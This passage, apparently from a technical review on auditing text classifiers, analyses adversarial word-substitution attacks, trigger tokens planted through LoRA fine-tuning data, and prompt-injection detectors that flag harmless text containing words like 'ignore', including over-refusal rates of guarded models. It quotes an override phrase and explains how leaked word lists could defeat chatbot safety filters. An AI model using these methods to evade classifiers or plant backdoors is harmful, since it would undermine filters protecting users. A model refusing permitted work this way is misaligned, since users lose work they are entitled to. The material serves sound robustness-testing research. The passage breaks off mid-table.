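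The PMI words probably failed because the classes are unequal in size. Since 89.5% of the training clauses are fair, a word that appears only in fair clauses has a PMI of log₂(1/0.895) = 0.16 bits, and no word can score higher. Without smoothing, every such word ties for first place, including words that occur once. The PMI list looks like a result of this: "berlin", "attribution", "addressing", "android", "sources", "organiser", "pc" and "unreasonable". The LMI list consists of common contract words: "information", "payment", "must", "provide", "person", "license", "rights" and "please".

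The gradient search can also choose from more words. One of its triggers was "another witness seems thus admissible scope testify usc", and most of the others contain similar courtroom language. Such words are probably rare in terms-of-service documents, so counts from the training data would give little information about them. The search ranks every word in the model's vocabulary, so it can find effects that the model learned elsewhere or by accident.

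The LMI trigger still matters because an attacker who obtains the training data can build it without querying the classifier. It was also fairly inconspicuous. When 19 participants tried to pick the altered sentence out of four, they found the LMI words harder to spot than search triggers of the same length that contained fragments, but easier to spot than those without fragments.

### Which networks rely on correlated words

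The type of network also affects how well correlated words work. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, compares three small classifiers: an LSTM; a convolutional network, which looks for short runs of words anywhere in the text; and a network with a single layer of self-attention, the mechanism in transformers that computes each word's representation from all the words around it. The table shows how often the Wallace search succeeded with three-word triggers.

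| Dataset and word embeddings | LSTM | Convolutional | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, learned from the data | 53% | 100% | 43% |
| Film reviews, GloVe | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Yelp reviews, learned from the data | 55% | 100% | 15% |
| Yelp reviews, GloVe | 81% | 91% | 97% |
| News topics, learned from the data | 30% | 100% | 2% |
| News topics, GloVe | 30% | 88% | 0% |

When the networks learned their own embeddings, the self-attention model was the most robust on all three datasets. Its triggers were also less tied to the target class. On film reviews, all 12 occurrences of "feels", a trigger for the convolutional network, were in the target class, compared with 1 of 30 occurrences of "mess", a trigger for the self-attention model. Li and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and convolutional networks expose correlations in the training data more than self-attention does. They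 suggest that self-attention discourages shortcuts because it represents each word in context.

With ready-made GloVe embeddings, the advantage disappeared on both sets of reviews. Triggers also transferred best between models that shared the same embeddings. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier is safe just because it uses self-attention. LEGAL-BERT, which has many self-attention layers, lost accuracy to LMI words.

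Li and colleagues also tested the five film-review words with the highest PMI. These changed the LSTM's predictions on 10% to 20% of texts, the convolutional network's on 10% to 50%, and self-attention's on none. The test was weak because the words were probably very rare. "Feels" ranked only 3,665th by PMI although it never appeared outside the target class, so thousands of words must have shared the top score. Words chosen by z or LMI would have tested self-attention harder.

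### Finding triggers without any data

*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who has the model can find triggers without the data. The method starts from a meaningless text, "the the the", and changes its words to maximize the model's confidence in a chosen class. For positive film reviews, the resulting "class impressions" were strings of words such as "energizes", "captivated" and "enthrall". The method then runs the usual trigger search on these artificial texts instead of real ones.

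The results matched those of a search with real data. On an SNLI model, both searches found "nobody", which cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%. On film reviews, the triggers from both searches cut accuracy on positive texts from 93.6% to 9.6%. This is weak evidence about spurious words, because the data-free trigger was "useless endurance useless". The researchers meant to exclude sentiment words, but "useless" is a good reason to expect a negative review.

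To find out which words end up in the class impressions, Singla and colleagues measured how much each word reveals about the label with its entropy:

H(Y | w) = − Σ p(k | w) log₂ p(k | w), summed over the classes k.

With two classes, the entropy is 1 if the word is equally common in both and 0 if it appears in only one. A word that appears in 200 reviews, 150 of them negative, has an entropy of 0.81. Like PMI, the measure ignores how often the word occurs, so a word that appears once gets a perfect score of 0. In all three datasets tested, words from the class impressions had lower average entropy than randomly chosen words.

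The class-impression words are less closely tied to PMI than the paper suggests. For SNLI, it lists "naked", "sleeping" and "tv" above the 99.9th percentile for contradiction, but these examples are hand-picked. On average, the class-impression words fall between the 68th and 71st percentile for the three labels, while randomly chosen words would average about the 50th. What the models learn about a class evidently includes much besides the words most strongly associated with it.

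Singla and colleagues also added words from one class's impressions to real pairs of another class. Neutral words such as "championship" and "aunts" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to below 1%, and contradiction words such as "nap" and "olives" cut it to between 2% and 9%. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell only from 79% to between 65% and 71%. In their discussion, Singla and colleagues mistakenly describe contradiction words as the harmless ones, but the accuracies and the caption of their results table match the pattern that Wallace and colleagues found. They also argue that a class with fewer tell-tale words is more robust, but once the mistake is corrected, contradiction has some of the strongest tell-tale words and is still the hardest class to attack.

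### How many texts can one word flip?

A universal trigger sits in the same place in every text. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) instead let the attacker replace any one word of the text, and measured how much harm each word in the vocabulary could do. The study appeared in *Expert Systems* in July 2025.

They define the single-word flip capability κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction changes when w replaces a word in at least one position, and the robustness ρ as the share of all text–word pairs for which no such replacement changes the prediction. Both come from a table A with a row for each text and a column for each word, where 1 means that the word can change the text's prediction. In this made-up example, a classifier has correctly labelled four business stories.

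| Text | "linux" | "striker" | "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Story 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Story 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Eight of the 12 cells are 0, so ρ = 8/12 = 0.67. The average κ is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.33, and the two add up to 1. This always holds, because the average κ is the share of ones in the table and ρ is the share of zeros:

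ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w), summed over all words w in the vocabulary V.

Most texts can be vulnerable even when ρ is high. In the example, two thirds of the pairs are safe, but three of the four stories have at least one 1, which is all an attacker needs. If Story 1 had three of the four 1s and Story 2 had the other, ρ would still be 0.67, but only two stories would be vulnerable. An auditor should therefore report the share of vulnerable texts alongside ρ.

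#### Estimating the table

Filling in the table exactly is slow. A news text of 43 words and a vocabulary of 20,000 allow 860,000 substitutions, and the classifier must run once for each. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues filled in the table for a BERT classifier on one graphics processor, taking 197 hours for the AG dataset (news topics) and 115 hours for MR (film reviews).

Their faster method masks one position k at a time and runs the classifier once on each masked text s_k. It then estimates the log probability of the correct label y with word w in the gap:

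u = log f(y | s_k) + ∇ · (e_w − e_mask).

Here ∇ is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the mask's embedding, and e_w and e_mask are the embeddings of the word and the mask. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 with the mask in place, which is a log probability of −0.22. If the gradient term for "linux" is −0.90, then u is −1.12, or a probability of about 0.33. With two classes, this suggests that "linux" would flip the prediction.

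The estimate treats the classifier as linear, so the method uses it only to decide what to try first. The method tests substitutions in order of u until a set number in a row fail, 512 by default. It then tries words that have already flipped many texts with the same label, each in its most promising position, until it reaches the same limit.

The method counts every untested substitution as a failure, so it can only underestimate κ and overestimate ρ. It estimates ρ at 91.5% on AG, where the exact value is 90.9%, and at 86.4% on MR, where the exact value is 83.8%. It therefore misses about 7% of the possible flips on AG and 16% on MR.

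#### What the exact figures show

On AG, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and on MR at least 12.4%. The top 0.1% of words reached 38.7% on AG and 49.4% on MR.

*A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), the MIT news article on the study, misreports this last result. It states that a tenth of a percent of the words could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications, but the study's percentages are the share of texts that one such word can flip. Even if each of the top 0.1% of words flipped every text, they would account for only about 1% of all flips on AG and 0.6% on MR, because so many other words each flip some texts.

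κ can overstate the effect of ordinary words because each substitution also removes a word, and κ counts any resulting flip as the new word's effect. If a positive prediction depends on "brilliant", then replacing "brilliant" with almost anything may flip it. This could explain why nearly every word flips some texts, and why the average κ (9.1% on AG and 16.2% on MR) is not far above the level that 95% of words reach. An auditor could correct for this by ignoring flips that also occur when a mask replaces the same word. The fast method already computes the probabilities this requires.

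κ also takes no account of meaning or grammar. A word that turns praise into criticism counts as flipping the text, even though the classifier is right to change its answer.

### SP-Attack

SP-Attack picks its words from the table but also takes meaning and grammar into account. It tries the 50 words with the highest κ in every position of a text until it finds 50 versions that change the prediction or runs out of candidates. It then returns the version with the best combined score for fluency and similarity to the original. The attack counts as successful only if a sentence encoder gives the two texts a cosine similarity above 0.8.

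The table compares its success rates on BERT with those of two attacks that may change several words. TextFooler swaps in synonyms, and CLARE uses a language model to propose edits. The "one word" columns count only successes that changed a single word.

| Dataset | SP-Attack | CLARE, all | CLARE, one word | TextFooler, all | TextFooler, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG (news topics) | 82.7% | 84.4% | 32.6% | 65.2% | 11.1% |
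| MR (film reviews) | 93.5% | 90.0% | 59.6% | 72.4% | 35.6% |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 82.1% | 87.5% | 57.6% | 63.6% | 28.8% |
| HATE (hate speech) | 92.1% | 83.6% | 49.0% | 57.2% | 33.9% |

SP-Attack changes one well-chosen word and succeeds about as often as CLARE does with multi-word edits. It does so on AG even though ρ is above 90%, because it concentrates on the few columns of the table with the most ones. The one-word columns exaggerate SP-Attack's lead, because they count how often the other attacks happened to finish after one change, and those attacks were not looking for the best single change. Human raters judged that most of SP-Attack's texts kept their original label.

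SP-Attack saves computation only when someone uses it on many texts. It takes about 470 runs of the classifier per film review, against 1,460 for CLARE, but estimating κ takes another 12,242 runs for each text in the sample. With a sample of 1,000 texts, which is what the researchers used to measure ρ, SP-Attack needs fewer total runs than CLARE only after about 12,400 reviews. A developer who tests a classifier on a few hundred texts would need fewer runs with CLARE.

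An attacker needs gradients to estimate κ, but anyone can use the finished word list. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues give the example of an insider who leaks it to outsiders. Companies increasingly use text classifiers to check what their chatbots tell customers, for example to stop a bank's chatbot from giving financial advice. If the list for such a classifier leaked, outsiders would have a small set of words to try.

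### Are the most damaging words tied to a class?

The most damaging words seem to be tied to a class. On AG, seven of the ten words with the highest κ relate to technology, and "Linux" alone can flip the classification of 49% of the texts. The word "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business stories as technology. On MR, most of the top ten are negative words such as "never". Nouns make up 899 of the top 1,000 words on AG but only 516 on MR, where verbs account for 330.

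Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues also removed each of the top ten words from the texts that contained it. On AG, accuracy hardly changed, so the rest of the article was enough to identify the topic, but inserting the same words into other articles caused many errors. For example, the classifier can usually recognise technology news without "Linux", but gives the word far too much weight in other articles. On MR, removing the words lowered accuracy more, although it stayed above 70% for eight of the ten. Some of that loss is legitimate, because deleting "never" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

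This evidence covers only ten words per dataset, and the researchers did not compare κ with PMI, LMI or any other measure of correlation. An auditor could make such a comparison by ranking the vocabulary by both κ and z. Words high on both lists would be clues the model learned from the data. Words with a high κ but a low z, like the courtroom terms in the contract study, would show what an auditor would miss by only counting words.

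TOKI would also tend to accept "Linux" as a relevant topical keyword, even though in this classifier the word can outweigh a whole article about something else.

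## Testing large language models used as classifiers

Nearly all the classifiers in these attack studies are about the size of BERT and learned their task from thousands of labelled texts. A developer can use a large language model as a classifier by describing the classes in an instruction, adding a few labelled examples to the prompt, or fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a labelled set. A link between a word and a label can come from the general text used in pretraining, the examples in the prompt, or the fine-tuning set, and each source requires a different test.

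### Instructions alone

A model that classifies from an instruction alone gets its word associations from pretraining text, which an auditor can rarely inspect. Word counts from a labelled test set can still suggest which words to test. The auditor keeps the instruction fixed, edits the text and records how the probability of each label changes. This works even through an online service, provided it returns the probabilities of its output tokens (words or word pieces) and each label is a single token, such as a digit.

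Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, used this set-up to attack GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from July 2024, and OpenChat, an open model of similar age. On a small separate set of texts, they used SHAP to measure how much each word contributed to each class. To push a text from class A to class B, they ranked its words by

ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w)

and replaced the highest-ranked ones with synonyms. Each synonym needed a cosine similarity above 0.65 to the original word, and the whole text had to stay above 0.95. The table shows how often synonym swaps led to any wrong label.

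| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (English, 6,840 texts) | BERT, fine-tuned | 95% | 2.27% |
| | OpenChat | 85% | 7.44% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 7.65% |
| Polish Wikipedia (358 texts) | BERT, fine-tuned | 99% | 1.68% |
| | OpenChat | 99% | 0% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 0.28% |

The AG News percentages appear to be shares of all 6,840 texts, including those the model had already mislabelled. Among the texts that GPT-4o-mini first labelled correctly, the rate would be about 9%.

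The language models were easier to fool than BERT on AG News, but harder on the Polish articles. BERT was trained on 120,000 AG News texts, while the language models had only a short description of each topic, so more texts were probably borderline for them. In one example, replacing "state" with "commonwealth" changed the classification of a story about school funding in New York from world news to business. The instruction defined world news as international events, so the original label was already doubtful.

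Gniewkowski and colleagues conclude that attacks are more effective when they target a particular class. On AG News this was clearly true only for BERT, where 2.34% of texts ended up in the chosen class, compared with 0.74% when the attack had no target. The figures were 3.04% and 2.52% for GPT-4o-mini, and 2.61% and 2.65% for OpenChat.

Their ranking also determines only which word to remove, while the TOKI-guided attack also selects the replacement by its correlation with a class. Tung and colleagues tested this only on small classifiers, and GPT-4o-mini is now more than two years old. How well correlation-guided substitution works on the language models of 2025 and 2026 is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from success rates on BERT-sized models.

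### Labelled examples in the prompt

A prompt with only a few labelled examples will contain many accidental links between words and classes. Suppose it includes eight reviews, four from each class. A word that is unrelated to the label and appears in two reviews has a 3 in 7 chance of appearing in the same class both times. If there are 30 such words, about 13 of them will appear in only one class. Eight texts are too few for a significance test to separate these words from real clues, but rewriting the examples takes much less work than retraining a model.

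An auditor who suspects that the model picks up such links can plant one and then reverse it:

1. Add an irrelevant word, such as "cable", to all the negative examples. Then add it to a set of test texts and record the average rise in the probability of "negative". Call this d₋.
2. Move the word to the positive examples and measure the same rise again. Call this d₊.
3. Calculate (d₋ − d₊)/2, which estimates the effect of the examples, and (d₋ + d₊)/2, which estimates the pull that the word already had from pretraining.

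If d₋ is 0.20 and d₊ is −0.10, the examples account for 0.15 and pretraining for 0.05. This assumes the two effects are additive. The auditor should repeat the test with other examples and in other orders, because the result may vary between prompts.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the labels in the examples override the meaning of the text. It is harder to say how strongly a single planted word would steer a recent model, because Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in training data rather than in prompts. *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) did the same with dates, country names and HTML tags.

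### A planted word in the fine-tuning set

Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices B and A and uses

W′ = W + BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, rank 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

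In the simplest experiment, they added one date at a random position to the training texts of one class, and trained at rank 64. They then added a date to all 25,000 test texts. A model trained without planted dates assigned 14,003 texts to class 0 and 10,997 to class 1. A model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 98.7% of the texts to that class, and one trained with dates in class 1 assigned 98.0% to class 1. The table of these counts doesn't name the model.

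One date per text was enough, but this was the easiest possible shortcut to learn. Every training text of one class had a date and no text of the other class did, so the model could label them all correctly from the date alone. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in only a few of GPT-2's training reviews, so their results are a better guide to words that are linked to a class in only a few training texts, though GPT-2 is a 2019 model.

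In a harder experiment, the researchers added tokens to only half the texts of one class, but enough to equal 10% of each text's length. They compared accuracy on clean test texts with accuracy on test texts where the tokens appeared in the same pattern as in training. The table shows the gain in accuracy from the tokens, in percentage points.

| Model | Film reviews, rank 1 | Film reviews, rank 64 | CommonSenseQA, rank 1 | CommonSenseQA, rank 64 |
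|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic-embed-xs (22 million parameters) | 20.1 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| OpenELM (270 million) | 18.5 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| OpenELM (3 billion) | 8.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Llama 3's small gain on the film reviews is weak evidence that it is robust, because it was already accurate and may have relied on the tokens completely without gaining much. The tokens can correct mistakes only in half of one class, so they can raise the average accuracy of the two classes by at most a quarter of that class's error rate. A model that mislabels 4% of that class without the tokens can therefore gain at most one percentage point.

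Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, gained 12.3 points on the film reviews. By the same arithmetic, it must have mislabelled at least 49% of the reviews in the affected class when the dates were missing, about as bad as guessing. Size evidently doesn't prevent the problem. To compare models fairly, an auditor should add the token to texts of the other class and count how many labels change.

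The study's advice on LoRA settings is less certain. High ranks reduced the gain on film reviews in this experiment, but when the researchers planted only one token per text, high ranks increased the gain for the 22-million-parameter model. The researchers also state that longer training doesn't help, but in their figures the gain for this model at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. By then rank 64 was only about one point better. The main experiments don't include ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so they don't show that LoRA causes the problem.

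An auditor who has the fine-tuning set can use the entropy H(Y | w) to look for tokens that nearly determine the label. Counting exact tokens may miss planted dates, because each date can be different and therefore rare. It is better to count all dates as one item, as Ravuru and Srivastava do with UNMASK's pattern rules.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also propose measuring how evenly the model spreads its attention across the tokens, again as an entropy. In one pair of reviews processed by the smallest model, the entropy was 6.90 with planted dates and 7.60 without. They suggest investigating whenever one class's entropy stays below 95% of the other's. The check requires access to the model's internals, and a difference in text length could also trigger it.

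Sometimes the auditor doesn't have the fine-tuning set. LoRA's changes fit in a small file called an adapter, and developers often download adapters that strangers trained. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) showed that poisoned training data can reliably hide a trigger in an adapter. Without the fine-tuning set, the auditor has to probe the finished model, for example by adding suspect words to texts with known labels.

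### When "ignore" sets off a false alarm

Prompt-injection detectors are widely used classifiers that often rely on class-correlated words. Prompt injection is text meant to make a language model abandon its instructions, often with a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". A detector blocks incoming text that it classifies as an attack. If it has learned to associate "ignore" with attacks, it may also block a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

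Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure these false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and selected those that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human raters removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. They compared results on these sentences with results on ordinary harmless texts.

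| Detector | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | NotInject texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o, with an instruction | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat, with an instruction | 39.0% | 23.6% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% |

The comparison between the two columns matters more than the NotInject figure alone. Llama 2 flagged nearly a quarter of the NotInject sentences, but it flagged even more of the ordinary texts, so trigger words can't be the main cause of its false alarms. GPT-4o's two rates differed by only four points. ProtectAI v2, a small fine-tuned classifier, had three times the false alarm rate on NotInject that it had on ordinary texts.

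The two sets also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test is to remove the trigger words and run the detector again. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, did this with 113 prompts that each contained three trigger words. False alarms fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI v2, and from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2, Meta's newer detector. They fell only from 58.5% to 47.7% for Lakera Guard, and from 87.6% to 86.7% for a detector by Deepset, so these two evidently react to something else in the prompts.

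According to the abstract, a single trigger token increases false refusals by up to 50%. The largest increase in the results is 49.4 points, for Lakera Guard, but this compares prompts containing three triggers with a different set of ordinary texts. Removing the triggers eliminates only 10.9 of those points. The Lakera result also conflicts with Li and Liu's. Their figure amounts to 42 false alarms in all 339 sentences, while the 58.5% reported here amounts to 66 in the 113 sentences with three triggers. The commercial service may have changed between the two tests.

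#### Language models trained as safety filters

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on NotInject. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word, 6 of those with two and 12 of those with three. For two models from 2025, the corresponding counts were 0, 1 and 4 for Qwen3Guard and 0, 0 and 3 for Llama Guard 4. Only Granite Guardian's increase is too large to be explained by chance. These models detect unsafe content in general, so their low rates do not show that a language model trained specifically to detect injections would avoid the shortcut.

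Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the guard models one piece at a time and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each. In one example, the probability jumped at "credit card details", and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. An auditor can use this method to find which phrase triggers an "unsafe" verdict, then vary the context to see whether the verdict changes.

Another defence fine-tunes the language model itself to resist injected instructions. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested such models on 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". Models trained with StruQ refused 70% to 71% of them, including documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences". Models trained with SecAlign refused 3.3% to 6.7% of general texts but 45% to 65% of texts about security. When Li, Yu and colleagues tested the same two methods on the three-trigger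 prompts, StruQ versions of Llama 3 and Mistral refused only 12.4% and 15.0%, and SecAlign versions refused 15.9% and none. The rates vary so much with the model and the test texts that an auditor can't use a published figure for their own system.

#### False alarms without trigger words

Li and Liu also devised a quick way to find a detector's trigger words, which was to give the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the detector flags may be a trigger word. They then wrote harmless training sentences containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector on them. They called the result InjecGuard and later renamed it *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

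PIGuard still raises many false alarms on other kinds of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the outputs of software tools used by AI agents, such as calendar entries and payment records. Liu obtained harmless outputs by replaying the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, without any attack. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these outputs, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. It gave the message "Password updated." the maximum attack score of 1.00. One of the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the outputs, and the other flagged none.

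Liu attributes such differences to the form of the training texts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of those from a second agent benchmark. Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar problem in *PIDS-Bench*, where a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its usual test set flagged about a third of the harmless prompts about security taken from public sources. No alarm threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. An auditor therefore needs harmless texts from the system where the detector will run, as well as sentences built around trigger words.

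## Judging whether an attack result is valid

An attack program records a success when the predicted label changes and the altered text passes its automatic constraints. But if the edit also changed the correct label, the new prediction may be right. An auditor should therefore check whether the classifier made a mistake before comparing attacks or looking for causes.

### Would a reader keep the label?

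The four altered texts that Tung and colleagues show for the TOKI-guided attack are not equally convincing. A film review is still clearly critical after "insipid" replaces "banal", so the classifier's switch to "positive" is an error. Changing "moderate" to "mild" leaves a toxic comment just as abusive, and changing "acceptable" to "accepted" hardly affects the emotion of a short message.

Replacing "depression" with "stressors" is much weaker evidence. The example comes from CAMS, whose labels name causes of mental health problems. The writer describes "a small victory against depression" while still in pain, and the correct label is supposedly "medication". After the swap, the text no longer names an illness, and stressors could easily come from work, so the classifier's new prediction, "jobs and careers", is not clearly wrong. A2T's replacement, "downturn", has a similar problem because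 it suggests the economy.

For an audit, the edited text needs to keep its correct label, even if its meaning changes. A2T also changed "religion" to "cults" in the toxic comment, which altered what the writer said but left the comment toxic. Conversely, an edit can keep the meaning but change the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

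### What a similarity score misses

Tung and colleagues report sentence similarity rather than asking people to relabel the altered texts. Similarity averaged between 0.92 and 0.996 for the TOKI-guided attack, depending on the dataset and the encoder. These scores are less reassuring than they seem, because most of any such score comes from the words the attack did not change.

Suppose an encoder simply averages the embeddings of a text's n words, all of them of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If an attack replaces k words with completely unrelated ones, the similarity of the two texts is

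cos = (n − k) / n = 1 − k/n.

With this crude encoder, replacing one word in a 20-word review with an unrelated word gives a similarity of 0.95, which would pass A2T's limit of 0.9. Rotten Tomatoes reviews average about 20 words, and the TOKI-guided attack changed 1.6 of them on average, so the crude encoder would score the results at 0.92 even if every replacement were nonsense. The two encoders in the TOKI study gave 0.92 and 0.95. Real encoders take context into account, so this comparison doesn't show that the replacements were bad, but the scores can't rule that out.

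Morris and colleagues found many reversals among texts that had passed the similarity checks of the synonym attack TextFooler. In one, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. In another, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which BERT labelled negative, as most readers would.

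Automatic scores can differ widely from human judgement. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that replaces words with suggestions from a language model and can also delete words. It fooled a RoBERTa fact-checking model on nearly every text, with an average score of 0.84 on an automatic measure of meaning. Human judges then examined a sample of the fact-checking texts, 96% of them aimed at this model. Only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. Fact-checking is a harsh test because changing one word can make a true claim false. The language model's suggestions also only have to fit the sentence, so they can include opposites.

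### What human readers found

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues asked people whether altered texts kept their original label. Multiplying the share of texts that did by the attack success rate gives a rough rate of valid successes, assuming the rated texts were typical.

| Attack on BERT | Film reviews: success | Label kept | Valid success | News: success | Label kept | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
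| TextFooler | 72.4% | 69% | 50% | 65.2% | 80% | 52% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 83% | 75% | 84.4% | 82% | 69% |
| SP-Attack (one word) | 93.5% | 93% | 87% | 82.7% | 87% | 72% |

On news, CLARE has the highest success rate, but SP-Attack is slightly ahead once invalid texts are removed. This reversal is uncertain because, if an auditor rated 100 texts per attack, the standard error of the difference between 82% and 87% would be about five points, as large as the difference itself.

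The same people also rated how similar the altered texts were to the originals, on a scale from 1 to 5. On film reviews, the averages were 3.93 for TextFooler, 3.96 for CLARE and 4.02 for SP-Attack. These are almost identical, although the share of altered texts that kept their original label ranged from 69% to 93%. Morris and colleagues had warned against asking about similarity, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

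*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* is the broadest study of whether altered texts keep their original labels. In it, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people a mixture of original and altered reviews of up to 50 words, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The altered reviews came from nine attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers. No participant saw an altered review alongside its original at this stage. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews.

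| Attack | Source of replacements | Correctly labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% |
| FGA | counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 71.1% |
| PSO | HowNet, another lexical database | 63.5% |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% |

For the other two attacks, the figures were about 87%. On the texts from BAE and CLARE, people did little better than guessing. This fits Fazla and colleagues' explanation for their own failures, since their attack, like BAE and CLARE, takes words from a language model.

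The two studies rank TextFooler and CLARE in opposite orders. The similarity limit that Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues imposed may have removed CLARE's worst results, and the studies also attacked different models. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reported yet another figure, with human labels agreeing for 92% of film reviews. An auditor therefore can't reuse a published label survival rate, even for the same attack and a similar task.

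Participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the untouched reviews, so the 28.1% they mislabelled after an attack is not the share of labels that the attacks changed. That share, q, can be estimated from h, the accuracy on originals, and a, the accuracy on altered texts. If a damaged text takes on the opposite label and people read it as accurately as before,

q = (h − a) / (2h − 1) = 0.169 / 0.776 = 0.22.

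If a damaged text becomes meaningless and people guess, q = (h − a) / (h − 0.5) = 0.44. Both kinds of damage probably occurred, because participants rated the clarity of the altered texts 2.6 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.4 for the originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether a text kept its label, although texts with more changes were less clear and looked more suspicious. So the TOKI-guided attack's smaller number of changes is not evidence that it preserves labels better than A2T. Where its lead over A2T is large, it could stay ahead even if many of its texts were invalid. On amazon_polarity, it flipped nearly twice as many reviews as A2T. If readers kept the label of 90% of A2T's texts, the TOKI-guided attack would still lead as long as they kept the label of at least about 46% of its own. On CAMS, where the gap was under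 five points, it would lose its lead if that share fell to 85%, assuming the same 90% for A2T.

An auditor can mix altered texts with untouched ones, withhold the expected label from raters, and never show the same person both versions of a text, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did. Adding a "can't tell" option helps separate texts whose meaning has reversed from meaningless ones. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, used a language model instead of human raters to assess their altered texts. This is cheaper, but they also ran their attack against language models, including GPT-4o, and a swap that fools a classifier might also fool the model judging the texts. Before relying on such a model, the auditor should compare its labels with human ones on a sample.

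Whether a text looks tampered with is a separate matter. People suspected computer alteration in 60% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21% of the originals. A spammer would want to avoid this suspicion, but a clumsy sentence with an obvious label can still show that a classifier relies on a spurious word.

### Success rates depend on the constraints

The TOKI study compares its attack only with A2T, an attack designed for speed. When Yoo and Qi ran A2T and TextFooler against the same BERT classifier, TextFooler succeeded on about twice as many IMDB reviews. This gap may not mean A2T is a weak baseline, because TextFooler had much looser limits. It accepted replacements with a word similarity as low as 0.5 instead of 0.8, could change more than 10% of the words, and could make 5,000 queries per text instead of 2,000.

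Morris and colleagues asked crowdworkers how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, between "not sure" and "agree". To raise the average to about 4, the researchers increased the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches for replacements in the same way as TextFooler.

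| Attack on BERT | Tested by | Minimum word similarity | Success, IMDB | Success, Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Yoo and Qi | 0.5 | 85.0% | 91.6% |
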